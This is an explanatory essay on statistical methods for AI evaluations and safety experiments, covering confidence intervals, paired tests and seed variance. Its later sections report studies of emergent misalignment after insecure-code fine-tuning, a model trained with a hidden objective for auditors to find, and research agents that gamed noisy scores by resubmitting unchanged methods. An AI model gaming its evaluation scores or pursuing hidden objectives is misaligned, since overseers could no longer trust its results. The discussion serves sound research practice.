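In the sleep trial, random assignment justified the randomisation test that produced the p-value. Researchers can do a similar calculation for two AI models by swapping the models' scores on randomly chosen tasks, but this comparison has no random assignment to justify it. They must instead assume that, if the models were equally good, each would be equally likely to do better on any given task, regardless of the results on the other tasks.

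Some tasks are hard for both models, and comparing the models task by task removes the effect of that shared difficulty. Related tasks provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. Comparing ten models with each other takes 45 statistical tests, so the results need to be corrected for multiple testing.

### Standard errors for a set of tasks

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks as a random draw from an infinite "super-population" of similar tasks. A model's score on task $i$ is then $x_i + \varepsilon_i$, where $x_i$ is its average score over many attempts at that task and $\varepsilon_i$ is the random deviation on one attempt. If the model attempts each of $n$ tasks $K$ times, the variance of its overall score is

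$$\frac{\text{Var}(x) + \text{E}[\sigma_i^2]/K}{n},$$

where $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of single attempts at task $i$. The standard error is the square root. With one attempt per task and pass-or-fail scoring, researchers can estimate it as $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, where $p$ is the share of tasks solved. A model that solves 24 of 40 problems has a standard error of 7.7 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval from 45% to 75%.

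The formula assumes that the tasks are independent. The questions in DROP, a reading test, are not, because all 9,622 of them are about only 588 passages. When Miller allowed for this with real results from Anthropic models, the standard error was about three times as large, so the questions gave only as much precision as about 1,030 independent ones. For another reading test, RACE-H, the standard error rose by 10%.

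Repeated attempts reduce only the part of the variance that comes from random answers. If the chance of solving a task is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across tasks, $\text{Var}(x)$ is 1/12 and the average $\sigma_i^2$ is 1/6. Compared with one attempt per task, two attempts cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds.

Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are, to avoid repeated attempts. In his example of true-or-false questions, a temperature of zero turns a 60% chance of a correct answer into certain success and a 40% chance into certain failure. The variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4. This is as large as the total variance of a single attempt at the normal temperature, and repeated attempts can no longer reduce it. Lowering the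 temperature can also shift the average score.

To compare two models, he recommends calculating the difference between them on each task and then the standard error of those differences. The table shows the smallest difference that a comparison would detect with 80% power, calculated with his formula on the assumptions that task difficulty is evenly spread and that the two models' chances of success have a correlation of 0.5.

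| Tasks | One attempt per task | Ten attempts per task | Unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 29 points | 15 points | 13 points |
| 100 | 18 points | 10 points | 8 points |
| 1,000 | 5.7 points | 3.0 points | 2.6 points |

A set of forty tasks can therefore distinguish a good model from a poor one, but it usually can't distinguish two leading models whose scores differ by five points.

### Intervals for one score

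Miller's intervals rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which averages of many independent observations approximately follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested how well such intervals work with few tasks. They drew a true success rate at random between 0 and 100%, simulated a model's results on 3, 10, 30 or 100 tasks, and checked whether the interval contained the true rate. They used 100 success rates and 200 simulated sets of results per rate at each size, or 80,000 sets in all.

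With 100 tasks, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer tasks it did so less often. An exact calculation under the same assumptions puts this figure at about 87% with 30 tasks, 77% with ten and 50% with three. Bootstrap intervals also performed poorly.

The failure is most obvious at perfect scores. If a model solves 20 of 20 tasks, the estimated standard error is $\sqrt{1 \times 0/20}$, or zero, and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. Bowyer and colleagues found such intervals for real models on a tool-use test with 20 questions and a mathematics competition with 15.

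They recommend Wilson's interval, the method behind Newcombe's interval for a difference. It contains every true rate for which the observed score $p$ would lie within 1.96 standard errors, using the standard error at that true rate instead of at the observed one. With $z = 1.96$, its limits are

$$\frac{p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

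For 20 of 20, the upper limit is 100% and the lower limit is 1/(1 + 3.84/20), or 84%.

They also recommend a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior. After twenty successes and no failures, the Beta(1, 1) prior becomes a Beta(21, 1) posterior, whose middle 95% runs from 83.9% to 99.9%. The two methods give nearly the same interval, and under both, a perfect score on twenty tasks is compatible with failing one task in seven.

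The main simulation favours the Bayesian interval, because the true rates came from the same uniform distribution that the interval uses as its prior. Bowyer and colleagues therefore repeated it with other distributions and with fixed rates. The Bayesian intervals were sometimes too wide, but they generally covered the true rate at least as often as the usual ones. The usual interval is especially poor for strong models. If a model's true success rate is 95%, it has a 36% chance of solving all 20 tasks in a set, and the usual interval then has zero width. Across all possible results, the usual interval contains the true rate only 64% of the time, compared with 92% for Wilson's.

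Some researchers already use Wilson's method. *Multi-Model Synthetic Training for Mission-Critical Small Language Models* (2025) reports a perfect score on seven anomaly-detection questions, with an interval from 65% to 100%. Without the interval, a reader might think the model had mastered the task.

Wilson's method doesn't work for related tasks or for scores averaged over several attempts. Miller's standard errors can be used for both, but they become unreliable when there are few groups of related tasks. In the simulations of grouped tasks, only a Bayesian model that included the groups came close to the intended coverage at every size.

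### Two models on the same thirty tasks

Suppose model A solves 18 of 30 tasks and model B solves 12. Fisher's exact test, which treats the results as if they came from two separate sets of tasks, gives a p-value of 0.20. But the models attempted the same tasks, and these totals don't show how many tasks both models solved.

| | Ten disagreements | Six disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Both models solve the task | 10 | 12 |
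| Only A solves it | 8 | 6 |
| Only B solves it | 2 | 0 |
| Neither solves it | 10 | 12 |
| Difference in scores | 20 points | 20 points |
| Standard error of the difference | 10 points | 7 points |
| Exact McNemar p-value | 0.11 | 0.03 |

The *exact McNemar test* uses only the tasks on which the models disagree. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour A or B, like a coin toss. If eight of ten disagreements favour one model, the p-value is 112/1,024, or 0.11, because ten tosses give eight or more heads in 56 of 1,024 possible sequences, and eight or more tails in another 56. If all of six disagreements favour the same model, the p-value is 2/64, or 0.03.

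A significant result at the 0.05 level needs at least six disagreements (tasks that only one of the two models solved), however many tasks the models attempt. Five disagreements that all favour model A give a p-value of 0.06. The disagreements must also be independent. If six tasks that only A solved were variants of two problems, they would count as about two independent disagreements, and the p-value would be about 0.5.

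*The Cost of Language* (2026) tested a modified way of generating answers in a model that reads both images and text. On 135 questions about visual similarity, the score rose from 76.3% to 85.2%, or 12 more correct answers. The Wilson intervals (68.5% to 82.7% and 78.2% to 90.2%) overlap, but this doesn't settle whether the change helped, because both versions answered the same questions. The p-value depends on how many answers the change corrected and how many it spoiled, which the paper doesn't report. It would be 0.0005 if the change corrected 12 answers and spoiled none, but about 0.11 if it corrected 30 and spoiled 18.

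When two models attempt each task several times, researchers can average each model's scores on each task and then randomly swap the two averages, which reverses the sign of the difference between them. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test of about 100 programming tasks with five attempts at each, repeats this 20,000 times to compare each model with the leader, and corrects the p-values with Holm's method.

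### What repeated attempts can and can't reduce

A second run could give a different result. If the models in the right-hand column tried the tasks again and the disagreements split seven to one, the totals could still be 18 and 12, but the p-value would be 0.07. Repeating the attempts reduces the uncertainty caused by variation between runs, though a score can also depend on the prompt and the grader.

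The table breaks down the standard error of one model's score on forty tasks by source. The figures for tasks and answers again assume evenly spread difficulty. The figures for prompts and graders are invented. They represent shifts in the whole score, such as when one wording of the instructions suits the model better or one grader is stricter.

| Source of variation | One attempt per task | Ten attempts per task | What reduces it |
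|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | 4.6 points | 4.6 points | More tasks |
| Randomness of answers | 6.5 points | 2.0 points | More attempts or more tasks |
| Wording of the prompt | 3.0 points | 3.0 points | Several prompts |
| Choice of grader | 2.0 points | 2.0 points | Several graders |
| Total | 8.7 points | 6.2 points | |

The total standard error is the square root of the sum of its squared components. Even with unlimited attempts at each task, it would still be 5.8 points. With a budget of 160 attempts, running 160 tasks once each gives a standard error of 5.4 points, compared with 6.7 points for running forty tasks four times each. Adding new tasks is therefore better than repeating existing ones, unless writing a task costs much more than running it.

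A prompt or grader biases a comparison if it helps only one of the models, as when a language-model judge gives higher scores to answers in its own family's style. If it raises both models' scores equally, the difference between them stays the same. Averaging over more answers reduces the grader's random errors on individual answers, but it doesn't remove a consistent bias.

How much repeated attempts help also depends on the tasks. In *HiBayES*, a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) ran four models on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI agents, with about ten attempts per task. On most tasks, a model either always succeeded or always failed. In that case, nearly all the variance comes from the choice of tasks, so ten attempts give little more information than one. A few repeats are still worthwhile, because a single attempt per task can't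 show how consistent the model is.

### Is a hand-picked task set a sample of anything?

Miller's super-population is hypothetical. Test developers usually write tasks or select them because they are interesting, easy to grade or hard for current models, rather than listing all possible programming problems and drawing forty at random. It is therefore unclear which other tasks the interval applies to.

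One option is to make a narrower claim, about only the tasks tested. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which is accuracy on exactly these tasks, from *generalised accuracy*, which is accuracy on the wider population of similar tasks. The choice of tasks adds no uncertainty to benchmark accuracy, but the randomness of the model's answers does. With forty tasks and ten attempts at each, the interval for benchmark accuracy extends about 4 points either side of the score, while the interval for generalised accuracy extends about 10. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the benchmark even though the evidence about similar tasks is inconclusive.

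The narrower claim, which covers only the forty problems in the test, is easier to defend but is seldom what people want to know. A company choosing a programming assistant wants to know which one will do better on its own problems. Like a doctor applying a trial to her own patients, it has to judge from experience whether the result applies to its own work.

Another reply is that the wider interval is useful even if the tasks were not actually drawn at random from a larger set. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* says its main interval shows how much the score would move on a different but equally reasonable set of tasks. This seems sensible if readers treat the interval as a rough guide. It may be too wide if the developers deliberately covered many types of problem. It is too narrow if the tasks share a source or style that the company's own problems lack.

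The way tasks are selected can also bias the comparison, and no interval corrects for this. Suppose developers keep only the tasks that model B failed on a first attempt, then test both models afresh. If B's chances of success on the original tasks were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, its average chance on the remaining tasks is 33%. If A is equally good on the original set and its chances correlate with B's at 0.5, A's average on the remaining tasks is about 42% (assuming a linear relationship). A would appear better by about eight points only because the developers kept tasks that B had failed.

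Researchers can test how much a ranking depends on the task set by resampling or removing whole groups of tasks. *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models* (2026) compared five small models on several standard tests. When the tests were resampled, the leading model came first in 52% of the resamples. When one test, BoolQ, was left out, that model came first in only 27%, and another came first in 67%. This evidence is too weak to identify a best model, although readers might infer one from a table of average scores.

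The most direct solution is to draw the tasks at random from a defined population. For example, a company could list the programming problems its staff solved over the past year and randomly select forty. Standard errors would then measure the uncertainty in generalising from those forty to the full list, though the company's future problems might still differ.

### Hierarchical models for few tasks

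Luettgau and colleagues argue that conventional methods such as those Miller recommends need at least 20 to 30 results per group of tasks, but testing AI agents may cost hundreds of dollars per task. They propose hierarchical Bayesian models that group attempts within tasks and tasks within subject areas. For GAIA, their model gave each task its own success rate and fitted the all-or-nothing results better than a simpler model did.

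These models can make better use of scarce data, but with fewer than twenty results, their estimates depend heavily on how similar the groups are assumed to be, as in the four laboratory tasks described earlier. Luettgau and colleagues also propose calling two AI models equivalent if one model's credible interval lies entirely within the other's. This rule is doubtful. If each model solved 10 of 20 separate tasks, the intervals would be identical, yet with uniform priors the true difference could be almost 30 percentage points in either direction. Researchers should instead compare the interval for the difference with a margin fixed in advance.

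NIST recommends similar statistical models without requiring a Bayesian analysis. It tested them on 22 AI models and three benchmarks and found that they could estimate generalised accuracy with narrower intervals than simple averages, though they require more assumptions. They also separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The AI models averaged about 83% on two parts of a reasoning test, but they were less consistent on individual questions about logical fallacies than on those about tables. Repeated attempts at each question would therefore be more useful for the fallacies.

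Official guidance now covers the basics of automated evaluation. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* was open for public comment until the end of March 2026. In July, ten governments' AI institutes and partners published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It recommends calculating statistical power before choosing the number of tasks, running each task several times and reporting uncertainty. It also warns that a model's answers can vary even at temperature zero, for example because of how a provider batches requests.

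The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends, as a starting point, that evaluators use 70 to 80% of the tasks to improve prompts and settings and keep the other 20 to 30% for the final score. It notes that these percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute number of tasks matters more. The recommendation is hard to follow with few tasks. With forty, only 8 to 12 would be left for the final score, and even if a model solved all of ten, Wilson's interval would run from 72% to 100%. For a small set, it is better to develop the prompts on tasks from another source and keep all forty for the comparison.

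## Testing a safety intervention with a few training runs

A lab that tests a safety intervention, such as an extra training stage meant to discourage deception, usually wants to know whether it would also improve the next model. Comparing one model trained with the extra stage to one trained without it can't show this. Two training runs that differ only in their random seed produce models that behave somewhat differently, so the model with the extra stage may be better by luck. A company choosing between two finished models doesn't have this problem, because it only has to know which of them behaves better.

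### A better model or a better training method

The lab can show that one particular trained model deceives less than another by testing both on many prompts, without further training, but to show that the training method reduces deception, it needs several independent training runs with the extra stage and several without.

Suppose the lab trains $R$ models per condition and tests each on $m$ prompts. A model's measured deception rate is the average for its training method, plus the deviation of that run, plus an error because the lab tried only $m$ prompts. If the runs deviate with variance $\sigma_b^2$ and single answers vary within a run with variance $\sigma_w^2$, one model's rate has variance $\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2/m$. Averaging over $R$ independent runs divides both parts by $R$:

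$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{R\,m}.$$

Extra prompts reduce only the variance from sampling prompts, not the variance between runs. With three runs per condition, 10,000 prompts per run, a deception rate of about 20% and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between runs, differences between runs contribute 25/3, or 8.3, to the variance of each condition's mean, while prompt sampling contributes 1,600/30,000, or 0.05. The standard error of the difference between the conditions is then 4.1 points. With three runs in each group, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.78, so the interval extends about 11 points either side of the estimate.

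If the lab treated the 30,000 answers per condition as independent, though many come from the same training run, it would report an interval of only ±0.6 points. It would then find a significant difference about 88% of the time even if the extra stage had no effect.

| Runs per condition | 100 prompts each | 1,000 prompts each | 10,000 prompts each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | ±14.5 points | ±11.7 | ±11.4 |
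| 5 | ±9.3 | ±7.5 | ±7.3 |
| 10 | ±6.0 | ±4.8 | ±4.7 |
| 20 | ±4.1 | ±3.3 | ±3.2 |

Beyond about a thousand prompts, adding more is nearly useless here. Detecting a five-point improvement with 80% probability takes about 17 training runs per condition.

### What reinforcement learning researchers found

Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for good results, ran into this problem years ago. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained a simulated runner ten times with identical settings but different random seeds. When they split the runs into two sets of five, the average learning curves looked like those of two different algorithms (p = 0.0016). This example shows that comparing averages can mislead, but it can't show how often five runs do so, because a valid test gives a p-value that small in only about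 one random split in 600. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), none of the papers that Henderson and colleagues reviewed had used more than five seeds.

Settings mattered as much as seeds. Three published implementations of the same algorithm scored 1,939, 834 and 205 on the runner task with networks of the same size. Another algorithm scored 2,201 with its default network and −1,180 with a larger one. Tuning only one of two methods therefore biases a comparison, as unequal prompting does, and running more seeds won't correct the bias. Henderson and colleagues also noted that some papers reported only their best few runs. *Let's Play Again* (2019) warns that choosing seeds this way is a hidden form of multiple comparison.

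In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) ran each of five algorithms 100 times on 26 Atari games. Published comparisons had mostly used three or five runs, but estimating the median score precisely took 50 to 100. One algorithm, CURL, had seemed better than another, DER, only because the papers reporting them used different scoring rules. DER scored higher when the same rule was applied to both.

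Few labs can afford a hundred runs, so Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting intervals instead of single numbers, showing the whole distribution of scores, and summarising it by the *interquartile mean*, the average of the middle half. The interquartile mean is a poor fit for safety research. If one run in ten produces a dangerous model, this average leaves out that run, which may be the most important result.

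Their intervals come from a bootstrap, which they found makes intervals too narrow with three runs. *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) uses the large-sample multiplier of 1.96, which also makes intervals too narrow with so few runs. For the average of three runs, a 95% interval calculated with 1.96 contains the true value only 81% of the time. The correct multiplier is 4.30.

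### Misalignment after narrow fine-tuning

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that GPT-4o gave hostile answers to unrelated questions after further training (*fine-tuning*) on insecure code, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and looked for it in 12 open models. For each model and seed, they fine-tuned one copy on insecure code and another on secure code. A language model then scored 720 answers from each copy on a ten-point scale. All but one of the open models had results from two seeds.

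They also re-examined the original evidence. Its best-known figure, 20% misaligned answers, came from eight questions that the researchers had picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. On the 48 questions registered in advance, the rate was 6%.

Schreiber and Goldstein call misalignment consistent if the two copies differ significantly on both seeds, as they did for two of the 12 models. The table shows how much less aligned the insecure copy was for five of the models.

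| Model | One seed | Other seed | Average | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 | 4.42 | 3.74 | On both |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 | 1.12 | On both |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 | 2.29 | 1.82 | On one |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 | 2.06 | 1.53 | On one (the other p-value is 0.051) |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 0.33 | −0.37 | −0.02 | On one, in the opposite direction |

The p-values treat the answers as units, so each one compares only a single pair of trained models. In the last row, the p-values for the two seeds would support opposite conclusions. The label "consistent" is also misleading, since two models without it had larger average effects than Qwen3-235B, which has it. If the seeds are the units, each model has only two observations, and the standard error must be multiplied by 12.7 to get the margin of a 95% interval. Even DeepSeek-V3.1, which has the largest effect,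 has an interval that includes zero, from −4.9 to 12.4.

The evidence for proposed remedies has the same problem. With a lower learning rate (smaller adjustments at each training step), the gap for GPT-4o shrank from 2.38 to 0.56 points, with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁵. No practical number of runs could produce a p-value that small, so it must come from counting answers rather than runs. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) tried different learning schedules for one narrow fine-tuning and found no strong run with better alignment at a similar or lower training loss. The two studies used different measures of how well the model had learned its task, so they don't directly contradict each other, but the remedy isn't established.

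Schreiber and Goldstein also recommend stopping the training early. For Qwen3-235B, the last checkpoint without a significant difference came at step 24 of 40 on one seed and at step 12 on the other. A lab that used the first run to choose step 24 would have stopped the second too late. Checking alignment during every run is therefore safer than reusing a stopping point from an earlier one. However, the absence of a significant difference is a weak criterion for safety, as it is in any test without a margin.

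*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes an error that more seeds wouldn't have caught. The researchers first found that a few well-behaved examples were enough to make a misaligned model behave again. Most of this rapid recovery turned out to depend on the length of the responses in the training data. Every run that used that data would have shared the fault, so the variance between runs couldn't have revealed it.

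### Automated and human researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested whether AI agents can find training methods that reduce problems such as deception and flattery. For each of ten problems, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a method, trained a small model with it for about half an hour, saw the score and tried again. For comparison, 28 human safety researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the problems, and each idea was run with three seeds.

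The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score, and the humans closed 20%.

The agents' figure is the best of roughly 150, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this biases it upwards. If all the methods were equally good and scores varied between runs by five points, the best of 150 would be about 13 points too high. The best of four human ideas, each averaged over three seeds, would be about 3 points too high. Under these assumptions, selection could explain a gap of ten points but not one of 65.

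Unequal effort is a more serious objection. The agents could revise their methods after seeing scores, while the humans had up to eight hours per idea and no chance to revise it. Chen and colleagues say this is why they don't treat the result as a direct comparison. It shows that a long automated search beats a single human attempt, but it is weak evidence about who has better ideas.

Some agents tried to exploit the noise in the scores. Of the 39 methods that the researchers flagged as cheating, 26 were unchanged methods that agents resubmitted to get another chance at a high score. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". One of these resubmissions reached the top three.

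The evidence that the agents' methods work at all is stronger. For each of the ten problems, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. If the methods were useless, this would happen about once in a thousand times. Because the units are the ten problems, the result supports a claim about the search process as well as about ten particular models.

The chosen methods also lowered the score on a test of following instructions for all ten problems, in five cases by 9.5 to 12 points. Each drop was within its own margin of error, so the methods passed the capability check every time. By the same reasoning as before, ten drops out of ten are hard to attribute to chance, even though some of the problems share a model and therefore a baseline score. Chen and colleagues say that the check rules out a collapse in capability but doesn't show that capability is unchanged.

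Most error bars in the paper reflect variation between test questions. In one comparison of 30 searches that started from a human idea with 30 that didn't, they reflect variation between searches, which a claim about how well the searches work has to account for. The two kinds of search did about equally well, but a comparison of that size has 80% power only for differences of at least 0.7 standard deviations, so human guidance could still help moderately.

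### Four teams and one hidden objective

Some safety experiments test people who inspect models. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that succeeded could examine the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send the model messages.

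The exercise proves that such an audit can succeed, although one successful team would have been enough to prove this. Three successes out of four give a very imprecise estimate of how often audits succeed, with a Wilson interval from 30% to 95%. That interval also depends on treating the teams as a random sample of auditors.

If access didn't matter and one team was bound to fail, there would still be a one in four chance that it was the team with less access, so the result doesn't establish that access made the difference. The teams may also have differed in skill, experience and choice of tools. Access to the weights came together with access to the training data, so comparing even a hundred teams divided in this way couldn't separate the effects of the two.

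With two teams per condition, there are six possible assignments, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.33. Detecting a difference between success rates of 75% and 25% requires about 12 teams per condition by the usual sample-size formula, and more with Fisher's test. All four teams also inspected the same model. More teams would make the estimate for that model more precise, but another hidden objective might be much harder to find.

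A better design is a crossover, in which each team audits several models with different hidden objectives, in random order and with randomly assigned access to each model. Some of the models should have no hidden objective, since a team that always reports one would otherwise look successful.

### Getting more from expensive runs

The table returns to runs that vary by five points and shows what a lab gains from different designs.

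| Design | 95% interval | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Three new runs per condition | ±11 points | The runs are independent |
| Three pairs with shared seeds, correlation 0.5 | ±12 | Shared seeds make outcomes similar |
| Three pairs with shared seeds, correlation 0.8 | ±8 | The same, more strongly |
| Three new runs per condition, spread taken from 20 earlier runs | ±9 | Old and new runs vary equally |
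| One new run with the extra stage, 20 earlier runs without it | ±11 | Equal spread, and nothing else has changed |

Paired runs can share the order of the data as well as the seed. With only three pairs, pairing narrows the interval only if the outcomes correlate at about 0.6 or higher. The correlation may be lower than the lab expects because, as Agarwal and colleagues point out, a fixed seed may not control all the randomness, since some calculations on graphics processors vary from run to run. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that software settings meant to prevent this may not cover every operation. Pairing probably works best when the intervention comes late, so that both runs can branch from one saved checkpoint. The result then applies to that checkpoint, and others might respond differently.

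Taking only the spread from earlier runs avoids the bias that an outdated average would cause. Schreiber and Goldstein's results show how much a better estimate of the spread can narrow an interval. Pooled over the 11 models with two seeds, the standard deviation of the effect between seeds is about 0.53 points. With that figure, the interval for DeepSeek-V3.1 is 2.9 to 4.6 points, compared with −4.9 to 12.4 from its own two seeds alone. This assumes that all 11 models vary equally, which is doubtful, as the two seeds differ by 1.36 points for DeepSeek-V3.1 and by 0.04 for the smallest Llama model. But the estimated effect of 3.74 points is large enough that the interval would still exclude zero if DeepSeek-V3.1 varied considerably more than the pooled figure.

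The design in the last row of the table is attractive when only the new method is expensive. If the single new run beats all 20 earlier ones, the one-sided p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05. This p-value is valid only if the lab decides in advance which new run will count.

A lab can do more runs with the same compute by using a smaller model. With the same training data, ten runs on a model with 7 billion parameters take roughly as much compute as one run on a model with 70 billion. The lab can estimate the effect and the spread on the small model, then check the result with one or two large runs. This assumes that the effect doesn't depend on size. Chen and colleagues found that their methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, but Schreiber and Goldstein found emergent misalignment on both seeds only in models with more than 200 billion parameters. A lab that had tested the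 effect of training on insecure code only in small models might have concluded that it was harmless.

A held-out evaluation guards against choosing a method because it happens to suit one test. In one of Chen and colleagues' experiments, agents tried to make a model less likely to obey instructions hidden in the data it processes, but they saw scores from only one benchmark. The agents' best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On one related benchmark it closed 2%, and on another it made the model worse, widening the gap by 12%. The held-out test must measure the same problem and play no part in choosing the method. Testing a training method also requires new training runs.

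Having another team repeat the experiment independently checks the most assumptions at once. A team that writes its own code and collects its own data can discover a fault in the original data, like the response lengths in *An Emergent Mirage*, whereas rerunning the published code will reproduce the fault. If the second team gets a different result, though, finding out why may take many more runs.

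### The case for publishing a single run

Some training runs cost so much that nobody will repeat them. If journals and labs rejected every result from a single run, other researchers would lose the only evidence about the largest models, and nobody could later pool those runs.

A single run can also settle some questions. If one model becomes dangerous after apparently harmless fine-tuning, and enough prompts confirm it, then such fine-tuning is not always safe. A single well-behaved model is much weaker evidence that a method is safe. Even after three well-behaved runs, the exact bound for zero events gives an upper limit of 63% for the share of bad runs, and getting that limit below 5% takes 59 runs without a bad one.

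The danger of calling results suggestive is that readers forget the label. Chen and colleagues removed parts of their system one at a time, with a single search per version, and called the results suggestive because repeated searches differed by more than the gaps they found. The full system scored 23.3%. The score fell to 17.1% without the forum where agents shared results, and rose to 29.4% when a stored literature review replaced internet access. Both changes are about six points, so a reader who takes the first as good evidence that sharing helps should also accept the second as good evidence that agents do better without the internet.

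A useful label includes the number of runs per condition, counting those the lab started and abandoned, and whether the error bars show variation across prompts or across runs. It should also include whether the lab chose the run before or after seeing its score. With that information, another lab can add its own runs to the published one instead of starting again.
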